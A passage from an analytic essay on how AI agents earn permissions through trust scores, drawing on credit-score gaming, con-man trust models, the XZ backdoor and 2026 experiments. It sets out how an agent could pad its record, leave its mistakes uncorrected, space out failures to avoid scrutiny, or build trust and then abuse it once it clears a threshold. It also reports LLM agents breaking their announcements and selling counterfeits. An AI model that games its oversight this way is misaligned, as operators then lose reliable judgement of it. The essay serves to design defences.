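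*Precision* falls when an agent reverses its own actions. With the default settings, it equals 1 − (reversal rate / 0.05), with a minimum of zero. An agent with 2 reversals in 50 actions has a rate of 4% and scores 0.20. If it adds 150 trivial actions, the rate falls to 1% and the score rises to 0.80. If it had left both mistakes uncorrected, it would have scored 1.00. People can exempt reversals that have an outside cause, but not those in which the agent corrects its own mistake. The incentive to leave mistakes uncorrected seems to me the worst of the five, since an operator would much rather have an agent that repairs its errors.

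An agent can raise Self-Assessment, Effectiveness and Precision all at once by splitting an easy job into many small, clearly permitted steps. This weakens the requirement that all five scores pass, which would protect well if each trick raised only one score. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, studying could be a student's best strategy because each trick did raise only one score.

The security section doesn't address provoked refusals, easy goals or padding with trivial actions. It does count revoked sessions, so an agent can't erase a bad session by getting it revoked. It also recommends separate records for different kinds of work, so that success with easy bookings wouldn't count toward a promotion to harder tasks. The main remaining safeguard is the person who must approve each promotion. But the standard summary lists the number of refusals and recoveries, so 45 out of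 50 would look impressive unless that person also read the log.

### Evidence from credit scores

People have strong reasons to game credit scores, and researchers have measured how much they could gain. In the United States, a cardholder can add someone else to the account as an "authorized user", who may spend on it but isn't liable for the debt. The account's history, including the years before that person was added, then usually appears on their credit record. Regulators wanted married women to build credit records from accounts in their husbands' names, but lenders generally reported all authorized users without saying which were spouses. From 2007, companies sold authorized-user places on strangers' accounts. Buyers received no card or account number and couldn't spend anything.

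In *Credit Where None is Due?* (2010), Federal Reserve economists Avery, Brevoort and Canner estimated how such a purchase could affect credit scores. They took 232,467 credit records from 2003 and added to each an imaginary 16-year-old account with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments. They then recalculated everyone's score, on a scale from 0 to 100, using a model that Federal Reserve staff had built to resemble commercial ones.

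Scores rose by 6.9 points on average, but for people with no more than two accounts of their own, they rose from 44.6 to 64.0. Over a quarter of subprime borrowers moved up to the near-prime range, where credit is easier to get, but only 7.9% of those with two or more recent delinquencies did. A good borrowed history is most valuable to someone with little history of their own, such as a newly deployed agent.

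The study was a simulation using an unusually good account, so the gains are closer to a maximum than to what buyers typically got. It also didn't track whether real buyers repaid their loans. But buying a place on an account doesn't in itself make anyone a better borrower, so I think it is a clear case of gaming.

Credit-builder loans are a harder case, because the borrower has to do something that resembles the behavior the score is supposed to measure. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (Burke, Jamison and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of one such loan at a credit union in St. Louis. The credit union puts $600 in a restricted account. The customer makes 12 monthly payments of about $54 and gets $50 back after each. The credit union takes no credit risk, but it reports the payments to the credit bureaus as if this were an ordinary loan.

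The trial included 1,531 customers who had expressed interest. Staff encouraged 789 of them to open a loan on the spot and told the other 742 to take a free online finance course first. Hardly anyone started the course, and staff often waived it, but the extra step discouraged people. Within 18 months, 30% of the first group had opened a loan, compared with 12% of the second.

Offering easier access to the loan changed credit scores by an average of −1.9 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Burke and colleagues call this a precise zero, which is fair for the effect of the offer. The effect of the loan itself is less certain, because the offer changed the borrowing decision of only 18% of people. Dividing by that share gives an estimated effect of about −10 points for those people, with a 95% range from roughly −40 to +19.

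The average also combines opposite effects. After six months, customers with the least existing loan activity had gained an estimated 15 points, while those with the most had lost 17. The second group fell behind on payments more often, apparently mostly on their other loans. By 18 months, there was no longer evidence that the effect on scores differed between customers. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator that funded the trial, highlighted a benefit for participants without an existing loan, whose chance of having a score at all rose by 24%.

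So the trial gives little reason to think that building a score teaches people to repay. Missed payments didn't change among the two-thirds of customers with less loan activity, and they increased among the rest. Yet the scores of customers who chose to take the loan improved by 11 points relative to those of customers in the same group who didn't. Since the average effect of the offer was about zero, Burke and colleagues conclude that these customers were improving anyway. If an operator offered agents optional practice tasks, and the agents whose developers chose them improved more than the rest, the operator could likewise be wrong to credit the tasks.

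Signing up for the loan was therefore informative even though the loan had no clear average benefit. Burke and colleagues suggest that credit bureaus should report these loans as a separate category. In an earlier version of the paper, they also found suggestive evidence that the loans made credit scores worse at predicting default in some cases.

### The cost of stricter thresholds

An operator who suspects gaming might simply raise the threshold. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, object that honest applicants pay for this too. They define the social burden of a rule as

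the average, over everyone who deserves to pass, of the lowest cost at which that person could pass

In a model by Milli and colleagues, the most accurate rule without gaming accepts anyone who is more likely than not to be a good risk. With gaming, people just below that threshold can get themselves over it, so the institution does better with a higher threshold. But some people who deserve to pass are then below the new threshold and have to game it as well. Milli and colleagues call the average cost to deserving people of getting accepted the social burden, and count it as zero for anyone who already passes. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions about costs, any rule that is more accurate than the original threshold also increases this burden.

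The burden of reaching a higher threshold can fall unevenly. In a sample of 301,536 credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Under an assumed cost for each extra point, raising the threshold widened the gap in burden between the two groups. The cost per point can also differ. If it is twice as high for one group, that group's burden is twice as large even when the groups are otherwise identical. For AI agents, the developer would bear most of this cost, and a small company might well pay more per point than a large one. Users would also lose out while a reliable agent lacked permissions it deserved.

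I find this objection convincing against raising the threshold on a bad score, but less so against improving the score. In the refund example, explanations can contribute at most 10 points, so a threshold of 16 would guarantee at least 6 points for checking. But an agent that already has 6 on both features would have to put 2 units of effort into longer explanations. An equally careful agent that writes little, with 6 for checking and 2 for explanations, would have to put in 4. If the operator scored only checking and set the threshold at 6, it would get the same guarantee, and neither agent would need any extra effort.

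Milli and colleagues assume that effort to pass never makes anyone more deserving, but they accept that the burden of that effort may be worth it if the rule encourages real improvement. The most direct way to encourage improvement is to score the causes of the outcome being predicted. This can mean giving up useful information, though the loss may be small. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without authorized-user accounts, a standard measure of its predictive power fell only from 57.1 to 57.0. The loss was generally larger for people with few accounts or short histories, so for an operator it will probably be largest when judging new agents.

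Operators can also choose varied tasks at random instead of letting the agent decide what enters its record. The agent then can't build its score on easy goals, and real skill is more likely to carry over to a new kind of task than a trick that worked on the last one. The hidden test cases in the AWS design work partly this way, since their results feed into the agent's trust score. Keeping the scoring rule secret is less promising. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can learn about a rule from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan make the same point and add that secrecy favors insiders.

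A separate minimum for safety, like the one in the AWS design, limits the damage from gaming the other dimensions, but an agent can game the safety score too. Operators' rejections cap that score, so an agent with 3 rejections in 10 proposals can score at most 70. If it then makes 90 harmless proposals and operators approve them all, its rejection rate falls to 3% and the cap rises to 97, although its record still includes the three dangerous proposals. An operator can prevent this by calculating a separate rejection rate for each kind of action, so that approved file reads can't offset a rejected payment.

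## Earning trust in order to abuse it

An agent that works honestly for a month and then steals hasn't gamed its score, because the good actions in its record were genuine. In *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*, Salehi-Abari and White illustrate the problem with Bob, a flour mill manager who delivers 50 kg of good flour a day to Carol's bakery. After ten good deliveries, Carol doubles her order, and Bob sends 100 kg of poor flour at the usual price. Carol cuts her order back to 50 kg, Bob goes back to good flour, and ten days later he cheats her again. One delivery in 11 is bad, but those deliveries make up a sixth of the flour.

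In a build-and-abuse cycle, an agent behaves well until it is trusted, abuses that trust once, and then rebuilds it. Salehi-Abari and White simulated such cycles against several trust scores. Under one score, whose penalty setting was ten times its reward setting, an agent that cooperated 20 times between abuses still ended up with a trustworthy rating.

### The price of restoring a score

For the Beta score, the number of good actions that make up for one abuse is easy to derive. With *r* successes and *s* failures, the score is (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2). It equals a target *T* exactly when

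(*r* + 1) / (*s* + 1) = *T* / (1 − *T*)

At *T* = 0.95 the right-hand side is 19, so *r* + 1 must be 19 times as large as *s* + 1. A recorded abuse adds 1 to *s*. To restore the ratio, the agent has to add 19 to *r*. In general,

good actions needed after one abuse = *T* / (1 − *T*)

An agent needs 4 good actions after each abuse at a score of 0.8, 9 at 0.9 and 19 at 0.95. Salehi-Abari and White prove this result in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* and point out that a cheat can use it without knowing any of the system's settings. The number doesn't grow with repeated abuse, so at 0.95 an agent that has already abused its position 20 times needs the same 19 good actions after the next abuse as after the first.

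Harsher penalties increase the number of good actions needed before each abuse but don't change this pattern. In another score that Salehi-Abari and White analyze, the cheat needs 3 good actions per abuse under mild settings and 18 under severe ones, and neither number rises with repeated abuse. The AWS design also has a fixed requirement, because its 50-action promotion window is the same after an agent's tenth demotion as after its first. The requirement would rise only under a rule that gets stricter after each abuse.

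The Beta score measures only how often an agent cheats. An agent that cheats once in every 20 actions scores about 0.95, which is still accurate in the sense that it behaves well 95% of the time. But the agent can choose to cheat when cheating is worth most.

### When an abuse pays

Whether 19 good actions are enough to deter an abuse depends on what the agent gains and loses. The condition below is a new, unpublished calculation that adds payoffs to Salehi-Abari and White's result. The payoffs go to whoever profits from the agent's actions, such as a dishonest developer.

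Suppose an agent earns *h* from an honest action on a high tier and *l* from one on a low tier. An abuse earns it *g* and enters the record with probability *d*. The agent's score is exactly *T*, the minimum for the high tier.

By abusing its position instead of acting honestly, the agent gains *g* − *h* at once. If the abuse enters the record, the agent drops to the low tier and needs *T* / (1 − *T*) good actions to return. Each of them earns *l* instead of *h*. The expected loss is therefore *d* × [*T* / (1 − *T*)] × (*h* − *l*), and the abuse pays when

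*g* > *h* + *d* × [*T* / (1 − *T*)] × (*h* − *l*)

With *h* = 2, *l* = 1 and *T* = 0.95, the break-even point is 2 + 19 = 21 if every abuse enters the record, so an abuse has to be worth more than ten honest actions. If only 20% of abuses enter the record, as after promotion in the earlier invented example, the break-even point falls to 2 + 3.8 = 5.8, and an abuse worth three honest actions exceeds it.

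Operators could try to deter larger thefts by raising *T*. To deter a theft worth 500, they would need a threshold of 0.998 with perfect detection, or 0.9996 with 20% detection. An honest agent that makes one mistake in 1,000 actions has a long-run score of about 0.999, so it would rarely reach 0.9996 and couldn't stay above it.

The condition assumes that future earnings count as much as present ones, that a recorded abuse leads to immediate demotion, and that good actions on the low tier count fully towards the score. It also assumes that the agent keeps its identity and that losing the tier is the only punishment. Fines or lawsuits would strengthen the deterrent, but several of the other assumptions make it look stronger than it is. For example, if the developer plans to retire the agent after five more actions, the agent can lose at most 5 through demotion, and the break-even point falls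 from 21 to 7 even with perfect detection.

The most fragile assumption is that the agent's score is only just high enough for the high tier. If the agent completes 19 more good actions after reaching 0.95, it can commit one recorded abuse and still have a score of 0.95. It never leaves the high tier, so it gains from any abuse worth more than the honest action it replaces. An agent with 98 successes and no failures can commit ten recorded abuses in a row without falling below a threshold of 0.9. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, describe the same weakness in a system of their own and call it "surplus trust".

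Demoting an agent as soon as someone detects a serious violation removes this loophole. Li and colleagues' design relies on a similar rule, because its score alone would allow one violation in every 100 operations indefinitely.

None of this deters an attacker who hijacks someone else's trusted agent through prompt injection. The attacker gets *g*, while the owner who built up the agent's trust is left with a demoted agent.

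### Cheating in a simulated market

Kerr and Cohen tested whether cheating is profitable in an online market that uses trust scores. They start from five weaknesses, most of which have close counterparts among AI agents.

- Reputation lag: a seller can go on cheating until buyers learn about the first case. A refund agent has a similar opportunity between its first bad refund and the first complaint.
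- Value imbalance: if all sales count equally, a seller can build a reputation on small ones and cheat on large ones.
- Re-entry: a seller with a bad reputation can open a new account.
- Initial window: buyers who rely only on their own experience are exposed until they have found reliable sellers. Operators who don't share records face the same problem with an agent that is new to them.
- Exit: a seller who is about to leave has no further use for a good reputation.

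The simulated market had 1,000 products, 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed whichever strategy was being tested. Every seller charged the same price for a given product. An honest seller kept 25% of the price as profit, while a cheat shipped nothing and kept the full price, four times as much. Buyers learned after 14 days whether they had been cheated and, in the systems that share reports, told every other buyer honestly, which is better information than real scores are usually based on.

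Each simulation ran for 1,000 days, and Kerr and Cohen compared profits over the second half. The table covers three of the five systems they tested: the Beta score, the related TRAVOS, and their own Basic Trunits, in which sellers must put up units of trust as security for each sale. It shows the average cheat's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's, so a figure above 100% means cheats made more.

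| Strategy | Beta | TRAVOS | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat at random, half the time | 62.9% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| Reputation lag: honest for 45 days, cheat for 15, then open new accounts | 59.2% | 73.8% | 101.2% |
| Value imbalance: honest on small sales, cheat on large ones | 126.2% | 225.1% | 35.3% |
| Re-entry: always cheat and keep opening new accounts | 229.0% | 310.0% | 291.7% |
| The last three strategies at once | 288.3% | 613.0% | 577.7% |

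Designers often test trust scores against sellers who cheat at random, and all three systems pass that test. Sellers who choose when to cheat do much better. The value-imbalance strategy is the closest to a cycle of building trust and abusing it, because the seller keeps one identity and maintains a minimum ratio of honest to dishonest sales. Under the Beta score, sellers using this strategy sold 20% less than honest sellers but earned 26% more. Given the profit margins, they must have cheated on about 19% of their sales by value.

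The same strategy earned even more against TRAVOS. Buyers in that system stop asking for other people's reports once they have enough experience with a seller. Kerr and Cohen suggest this slows buyers' response when the seller starts to cheat. An operator who stops consulting outside incident reports because an agent has always worked well in-house would be taking a similar risk.

The reputation-lag strategy worked against the Beta score the first time but then failed, because by the second round buyers had found reliable sellers and preferred them to unknown accounts. This defence depends on having alternatives, so it doesn't protect an operator who sends all refunds through one agent.

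These percentages come from simulations of one kind of market, in which two-thirds of the sellers were dishonest, so they aren't forecasts. Kerr and Cohen report one example run for each test, though they say results varied little between runs. They also set the attack parameters by hand to values that seemed reasonable. More careful cheats could probably earn more, so the 59.2% for reputation lag doesn't show that the Beta score is safe from it. The cheats also didn't need to know which system they faced, because they could run all three strategies from separate accounts and profit from whichever worked.

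Reputation lag is more dangerous where news spreads from person to person. *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies* (Sirur and Muller, 2022) simulates 400 users who tell their contacts about an attacker's good and bad deals. A user refuses to deal once the cheats they have heard about outnumber the good deals by more than four. An attacker who only cheats can therefore succeed at most five times per user, or 2,000 times in total.

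When a very fast attacker mixed 64 good deals at random among its cheats, it gained only about 64 extra cheats. It did far better when it completed the good deals first, waited until everyone had heard about them, and then cheated faster than warnings could spread. It then came close to the maximum of 27,600 successful cheats. This attack destroys the users' trust, so Sirur and Muller describe it as an exit strategy.

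The fastest attackers in the simulation acted thousands of times faster than the users shared news. Sirur and Muller accept that this may be unrealistic where communication is quick, and their results may not apply directly to a central record like the one in the AWS design. But even a central record can't reflect a problem until someone reports it. A software agent can issue thousands of refunds in a day, while the first customer may take a week to complain. Sirur and Muller suggest shortening the lag or limiting how fast anyone can act.

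### Sellers, borrowers and a software maintainer

There is some evidence of this behavior among real sellers. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) studied eBay feedback histories and found that sellers received more negative feedback than their lifetime average just before leaving. Some may have exploited their good reputations before they left. But others may have lost interest and shipped late, or left because of the complaints, and the pattern alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

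The harm from losing a good reputation is clearer. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8%, and later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first. In an earlier version of their paper, Cabral and Hortacsu use a model to explain the faster negative ratings by a drop in the seller's effort. A developer might likewise have less reason to keep an agent honest after it is demoted, because there is less reputation left to lose. The earlier version also suggests that some sellers built up favorable feedback by buying rather than selling, and being a reliable buyer is weak evidence of being a reliable seller.

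In consumer credit, the abuse is usually deliberate. Fraudsters invent a person, often by combining real and false details, and build a good credit history in that name. They then use up the whole credit line with no intention of repaying, which the Federal Reserve's *Payments Fraud Insights* (2019) calls "busting out". *A Case Involving Synthetic Identity Fraud*, from the credit-union association NAFCU, lists the earlier steps as timely payments, rising credit use and higher limits, all of which would normally count in a borrower's favor.

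Some fraudsters speed up the process by buying authorized-user places, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* on synthetic identities. The lender may not realize it has been defrauded, because an invented borrower who vanishes looks much like a real one who stopped paying. Where possible, the fraudster then reuses the identity, for example by reporting the invented person as a victim of identity theft, which can reverse the charges and reopen the credit lines.

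In 2013 US prosecutors charged 18 people over a scheme that had allegedly stolen at least $200 million, according to *Eighteen People Charged in International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, 2013). The group had invented about 7,000 identities, so the alleged theft came to almost $29,000 per identity. The group also used tampering and didn't rely on good behavior alone. When its leader received an 80-month sentence, the U.S. Attorney's Office said that the conspirators had doctored credit reports to increase their spending power.

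The XZ Utils case is the clearest example of someone earning permissions through useful work and then abusing them, though it involved no credit score. XZ Utils is a compression library used by many Linux systems. According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless first patch in October 2021. In the spring of 2022, several accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand over control. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and by March 2023 was publishing releases.

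In February 2024 Jia Tan published a release with a hidden backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on affected systems without logging in. A developer discovered it about a month later after noticing that logins were using too much processing power (Przymus and Durieux, 2025, *Wolves in the Repository*). The release had reached only test versions of major Linux distributions, and no one is known to have used the backdoor.

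Jia Tan wrote over 500 patches across several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). *Beneath the Mask* (2025) points out that most of Jia Tan's apparently legitimate work on XZ Utils is still in its source code. Przymus and Durieux count only eight malicious commits (recorded changes to the code). Counting those as 8 failures and the patches as 500 successes gives a Beta score of 501/510, or about 0.98. With that score, Jia Tan would have passed the threshold that Li and colleagues suggest for promoting an agent, even after the attack.

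Jia Tan's good record was also mostly for work other than publishing releases, which was the permission the attack depended on. Przymus and Durieux found that Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translation than code. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), explains in *xz backdoor* that the malicious files in the public code were harmless without a trigger, which was never part of that code. The trigger was in the release files that Jia Tan created and signed. Release files normally differ a little from the public code, so the addition didn't stand out.

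Jia Tan won these permissions partly through the record and partly because the complaints put pressure on Collin. A stricter demand for good work would probably have achieved little, because someone willing to spend more than two years preparing an attack evidently put a very high value on *g*. Przymus and Durieux add that even behavior that looks suspicious in hindsight is often indistinguishable from that of a keen and skilled volunteer.

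### Making abuse cost more and take less

One defense against the build-and-abuse cycle is to weight each action by its value. Suppose an agent handles $10 refunds and then steals $1,000. If all actions count equally, it can restore a score of 0.95 with 19 more honest refunds, worth $190 in total. If *r* and *s* count dollars instead, it needs 1,900 honest refunds, worth $19,000.

With the earlier payoffs in dollars, each refund on the low tier costs the agent $1 in lost earnings. The $1,000 theft then leads to a loss of $1,900 if it enters the record, so it doesn't pay when detection is perfect. With 20% detection, the expected loss is $380, so the theft pays. The penalty now grows in proportion to the theft, which makes the detection rate more important than the amount. In this example, no theft pays once detection exceeds about 53%, but at 20% any theft of more than about $3.20 does.

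In the value imbalance attack, cheats earned 35.3% of an honest seller's profit under Basic Trunits, compared with 126.2% under the Beta score. Value weighting probably explains much of this gap, though the two systems also differ in other ways. Weighting did not help against re-entry, because new sellers received an initial supply of trust units, and cheats who lost theirs could get more by opening another account.

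Operators also need to know what an action is worth. A refund has a known dollar amount, but someone has to estimate the cost of a leaked customer list. Heavy penalties also fall on honest agents. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, note that temporary network trouble can give honest participants a low reputation. Under the weights above, an honest agent that loses $1,000 through one mistake also has to process 1,900 refunds to recover.

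The other reply is to cap the loss an agent on any tier can cause in a single action. If recorded abuses always lead to demotion, designers can use the break-even condition as a guide to setting the cap. In the original example, the cap would be 21 with perfect detection and 5.8 with 20% detection. Unlike a penalty, a cap also limits the damage from an agent that is about to retire or that an attacker has hijacked, because it works even if neither the agent nor the attacker cares about future permissions.

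A cap on single actions isn't enough when the agent works quickly. An agent that can issue 1,000 refunds a day of up to $50 each could give away $700,000 in the 14 days that buyers in Kerr and Cohen's market needed to discover a cheat. Operators therefore need to limit the total value of actions whose outcomes they don't yet know. Basic Trunits does this by holding a seller's trust units until the buyer reports back, so that the same units can't secure two sales at once. A credit limit similarly restricts how much a lender can lose, but it applies to each identity separately, and the New Jersey group had 7,000 identities.

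Some actions are hard to cap. An agent can't delete 5% of a database as a trial if the task is to delete all of it, and a software release goes to everyone who installs it. For such actions, operators can require a second person's approval however good the agent's record is, as Tomašev and colleagues propose for some high-stakes work. Przymus and Durieux recommend similar changes for open-source software, including shared control of critical projects and builds that outsiders can reproduce and check. If someone had independently rebuilt the XZ release from the public code and compared the two, they could have found the extra trigger before the release was distributed.

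Caps and approvals reduce the value of promoting an agent, because much of the reason to promote one is to have it do large tasks unsupervised. Better detection can recover some of that value. In the example, an operator who raises the detection rate from 20% to 100% can allow actions more than three times as large with the same deterrent.

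## Whether AI agents learn to manage their reputation

AI agents won't necessarily cheat after a run of good conduct or pad their records with easy work, even though both can be advantageous. Kerr and Cohen wrote the cheating strategies into their simulated sellers, and people presumably carried out the XZ attack. Whether an agent built on a language model responds to the prospect of more permissions depends on how its developers train it, what they put in its prompt and what its memory contains.

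The argument that agents will learn to manage their reputation has four premises:

1. An agent's permissions affect how well it does on whatever its developers optimize it for.
2. The optimization covers a long enough period to include both the conduct that earns a promotion and the benefits that follow.
3. Some way of raising the score costs less than becoming more trustworthy.
4. The agent, or the process that optimizes it, can find that way.

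If all four hold, optimization will strengthen gaming just as it strengthens any other useful skill.

### What a good record buys

Permissions probably affect an agent's performance. An agent that has to wait for approval before every refund completes fewer refunds, so wider permissions help if its developers reward completed refunds. People also respond to an agent's record without a formal rule. A user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes.

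AI overseers seem to relax in a similar way. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, put four agents in a game they could escape only by entering a four-part password. Each agent knew one part. It could pay a coin to check a teammate's part or take it on trust, and a wrong password was fatal. Chen scripted one teammate to always be right and compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. Four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60–85%. GPT-5.1, for example, went from 2.8 checks per game to 0.4. One smaller model cut its checks modestly, and another hardly changed.

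Chen's results also suggest that an agent could draw less scrutiny from an overseer like Claude Sonnet 4.6 simply by spacing out its failures, without becoming more reliable. When the scripted teammate failed in two games in a row, the model later aimed 57% of its checks at that teammate, compared with 24% when the same two failures were far apart. The scripted teammate couldn't learn to space out its failures, so the experiment supports the third premise but doesn't test the fourth.

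### Agents that work on one task at a time

The strongest objection concerns the second premise. Developers often train agents on separate tasks, such as fixing a bug or answering a customer. The agent receives a reward at the end of each task and starts the next one afresh. An agent trained this way gains nothing from permissions it might receive next month.

Suppose an agent loses 1 unit of reward on its current task by spending extra effort on making its record look good, but this earns it a promotion that brings 3 more units on later tasks. Training that counts only the current task discourages the effort, because its net value is −1. With the same agent, score and permission rule, training that also counts the later tasks encourages it, because the net value is +2.

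One reply is that memory can connect the tasks even if training didn't. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), GPT-5.1 agents play repeated games of Avalon, a hidden-role game, and carry written reflections on each player from one game to the next.

Some evidence suggests that models adjust their honesty when they can remember the consequences. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent made a private plan, announced an intention and then acted. It also rated how much it trusted each of the others, and saw those ratings when it planned the next round.

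One of the games was the Diner's Dilemma, in which people who split a bill are each tempted to order something expensive. Claude Opus 4.6 acted against its own announcements 100% of the time in the first round, 6% in the second and 12–28% after that. In another game, where one player must bear a cost for the whole group, the rate for GPT-5.2 rose from 10% to between 33% and 38%.

These changes are consistent with learning from experience, but Shi and colleagues note that the models' sensitivity to prompts could also explain them. An agent may also break its announcement without trying to exploit anyone. Llama agents in the Diner's Dilemma usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

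Selection among versions can also produce agents that manage their reputation, even if every version is short-sighted. Suppose a developer runs 100 versions of an agent. Five of them happen to behave in a way that wins early promotion, so they earn more than the other 95. Each month the developer replaces the 20 lowest earners with copies of the 20 highest. The number of versions with this behavior rises from 5 to 10, then 20, 40, 60, 80 and, after six months, 100, although no version ever received a reward for being promoted. Real developers compare far fewer versions, and ordinary noise in earnings could hide the advantage, so the process would usually be slower and might fail.

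The simplest reply to the single-task objection is that operators may tune agents to win promotions. A company that sells refund agents can read the scoring rule, try different prompts and keep the one that reaches the top tier soonest. The objection fails in such cases because the company has a stake in later permissions even if the agent doesn't.

### Hidden incentives

Researchers studied the effect of selection well before language-model agents were common. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system will change its own future inputs to do better. A news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better, but also by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. An agent does something similar when it acts to get easier or more profitable work later.

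They call an incentive *present* if a behavior would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would pick up that behavior given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it wouldn't. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. In these terms, the single-task objection is that the incentive to win promotions is present but hidden.

One test is a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move, so its reward depends on both its current move and the one before.

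| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises a learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next, so a learner that always defects averages −0.5 per round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximize only the current round's reward, so they should defect. Cooperating here is like working to build a good record, because the benefit comes later.

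Under ordinary training the learners almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. With this addition the learners often cooperated, even though each still learned only from its current reward. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

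Learners cooperated even when selection took place after every round and was based only on that round's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, and so is already receiving the benefit. Similarly, a developer who compares versions of an agent only on this week's results will still favor a version whose past conduct earned it wider permissions.

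The remedy was to keep moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited whichever one came next. This brought cooperation close to its original level in most settings, though cooperation was still as high as 20% with small populations and very frequent selection. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender. For AI agents, the closest equivalent might be to compare versions using randomly assigned permissions instead of the ones each version had earned.

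The learners were tiny, some with a single adjustable number, and the games were artificial, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the effect occurs in practice. They do show that a short-sighted training signal doesn't rule out far-sighted behavior if developers also select among the trained learners.

### Language-model sellers with star ratings

Two experiments from 2026 used agents more like those that permission systems would govern. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested language-model sellers on the five weaknesses that Kerr and Cohen identified. In their simulation, TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The researchers ran it five times in each condition.

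A high-quality product cost the seller $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. Buyers saw only the advertised quality before paying, so a seller who passed off a low-quality product as high-quality made $6, compared with $4 for an honest high-quality sale and $1 for an honest low-quality one. Buyers then rated each purchase thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

In every round the researchers also asked each seller five questions, one for each weakness, and each question let the seller choose whether to exploit that weakness. The answers didn't enter the sellers' memory, so they couldn't affect later trades.

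| Weakness | Chose to exploit it | Scenario in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | 100% | An imagined final round, after which the seller's reputation disappears |
| Re-entry | 63.4% | Many bad reviews for past fraud, and the chance of a clean record |
| Initial window | 43.4% | The start of the market, with no history for buyers to see |
| Value imbalance | 23.2% | Cutting prices to build a high reputation quickly |
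| Reputation lag | 16.2% | A delay before buyers' feedback becomes visible |

Lei and colleagues conclude that the agents exploited these weaknesses on their own, without explicit instruction. The wording of the questions gives good reason to doubt this. Each question describes an exploit and offers it as option A, so a seller could agree to a plan without having to think of one. The re-entry question attributes past fraud to every seller, including honest ones. The question about value imbalance concerns price cuts, which the market didn't allow. The exit question contrasts selling low quality with staying honest, although a seller can honestly advertise a low-quality product as low quality. The 100% result therefore shows that GPT-4o accepts the logic of a final round when the question spells it out, which is much weaker evidence of autonomous exploitation than a seller working out that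 logic alone.

The sellers' actions are better evidence. They used a command to re-enter the market with a fresh reputation 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller. In the same results, 26% of the units they listed were counterfeit, meaning low-quality goods advertised as high-quality. Deception also came up more often in their written reasoning in rounds 8 to 10, as the end approached. But the researchers had told the sellers that profit was their only objective and that they could advertise any quality they liked. The researchers had also told them how much each kind of cheating would earn and listed the re-entry command among the available actions.

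The ratings also had no effect on sales, because buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer. A seller therefore gained nothing by avoiding a bad reputation or replacing it with a fresh one. A seller that maximized profit would have spent its whole $18 budget on nine counterfeits in every round. Ten such sellers would have made $5,400 over ten rounds. The actual sellers made $1,234, less than the $1,600 they could have earned by honestly selling only high-quality goods.

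These agents cheated, but not very well. They may have been following the line in their instructions that higher ratings might attract more buyers, or GPT-4o's training may have made it less likely to cheat. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a newer one might do the arithmetic better.

### Staking money on a claim

In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant to a product by staking money on its advertised quality. The stake was $8 for a high-quality claim. A buyer who received a counterfeit could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the stake. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *p*, the seller's expected profit from a warranted counterfeit is

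6 − 8*p*

This is less than the $4 from an honest sale whenever *p* is above 1/4.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeits sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All products sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' net benefit | $776 | $1,485 |

The fall in counterfeits is large, even allowing for standard deviations of 21.5 and 9.4 across five runs. But the stakes probably didn't cause it in the way the formula suggests. Warrants were optional and buyers bought everything, so a seller could still sell an unwarranted counterfeit and keep the full $6. Apparently no seller ever lost a stake. Profit from the 14.0 counterfeits averaged $84, or exactly $6 each, and the buyers' total is fully accounted for without any compensation.

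The option to stake money seems to have been enough to shift the sellers toward honest goods. But the instructions in this version discussed honest and misleading claims at length, so some of the effect may have come from the text rather than the money. The incentive would be real in a market where buyers avoided goods sold without a warrant. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) supports the general idea with an economic model in which financial penalties can change an agent's incentives when reputation alone is not enough.

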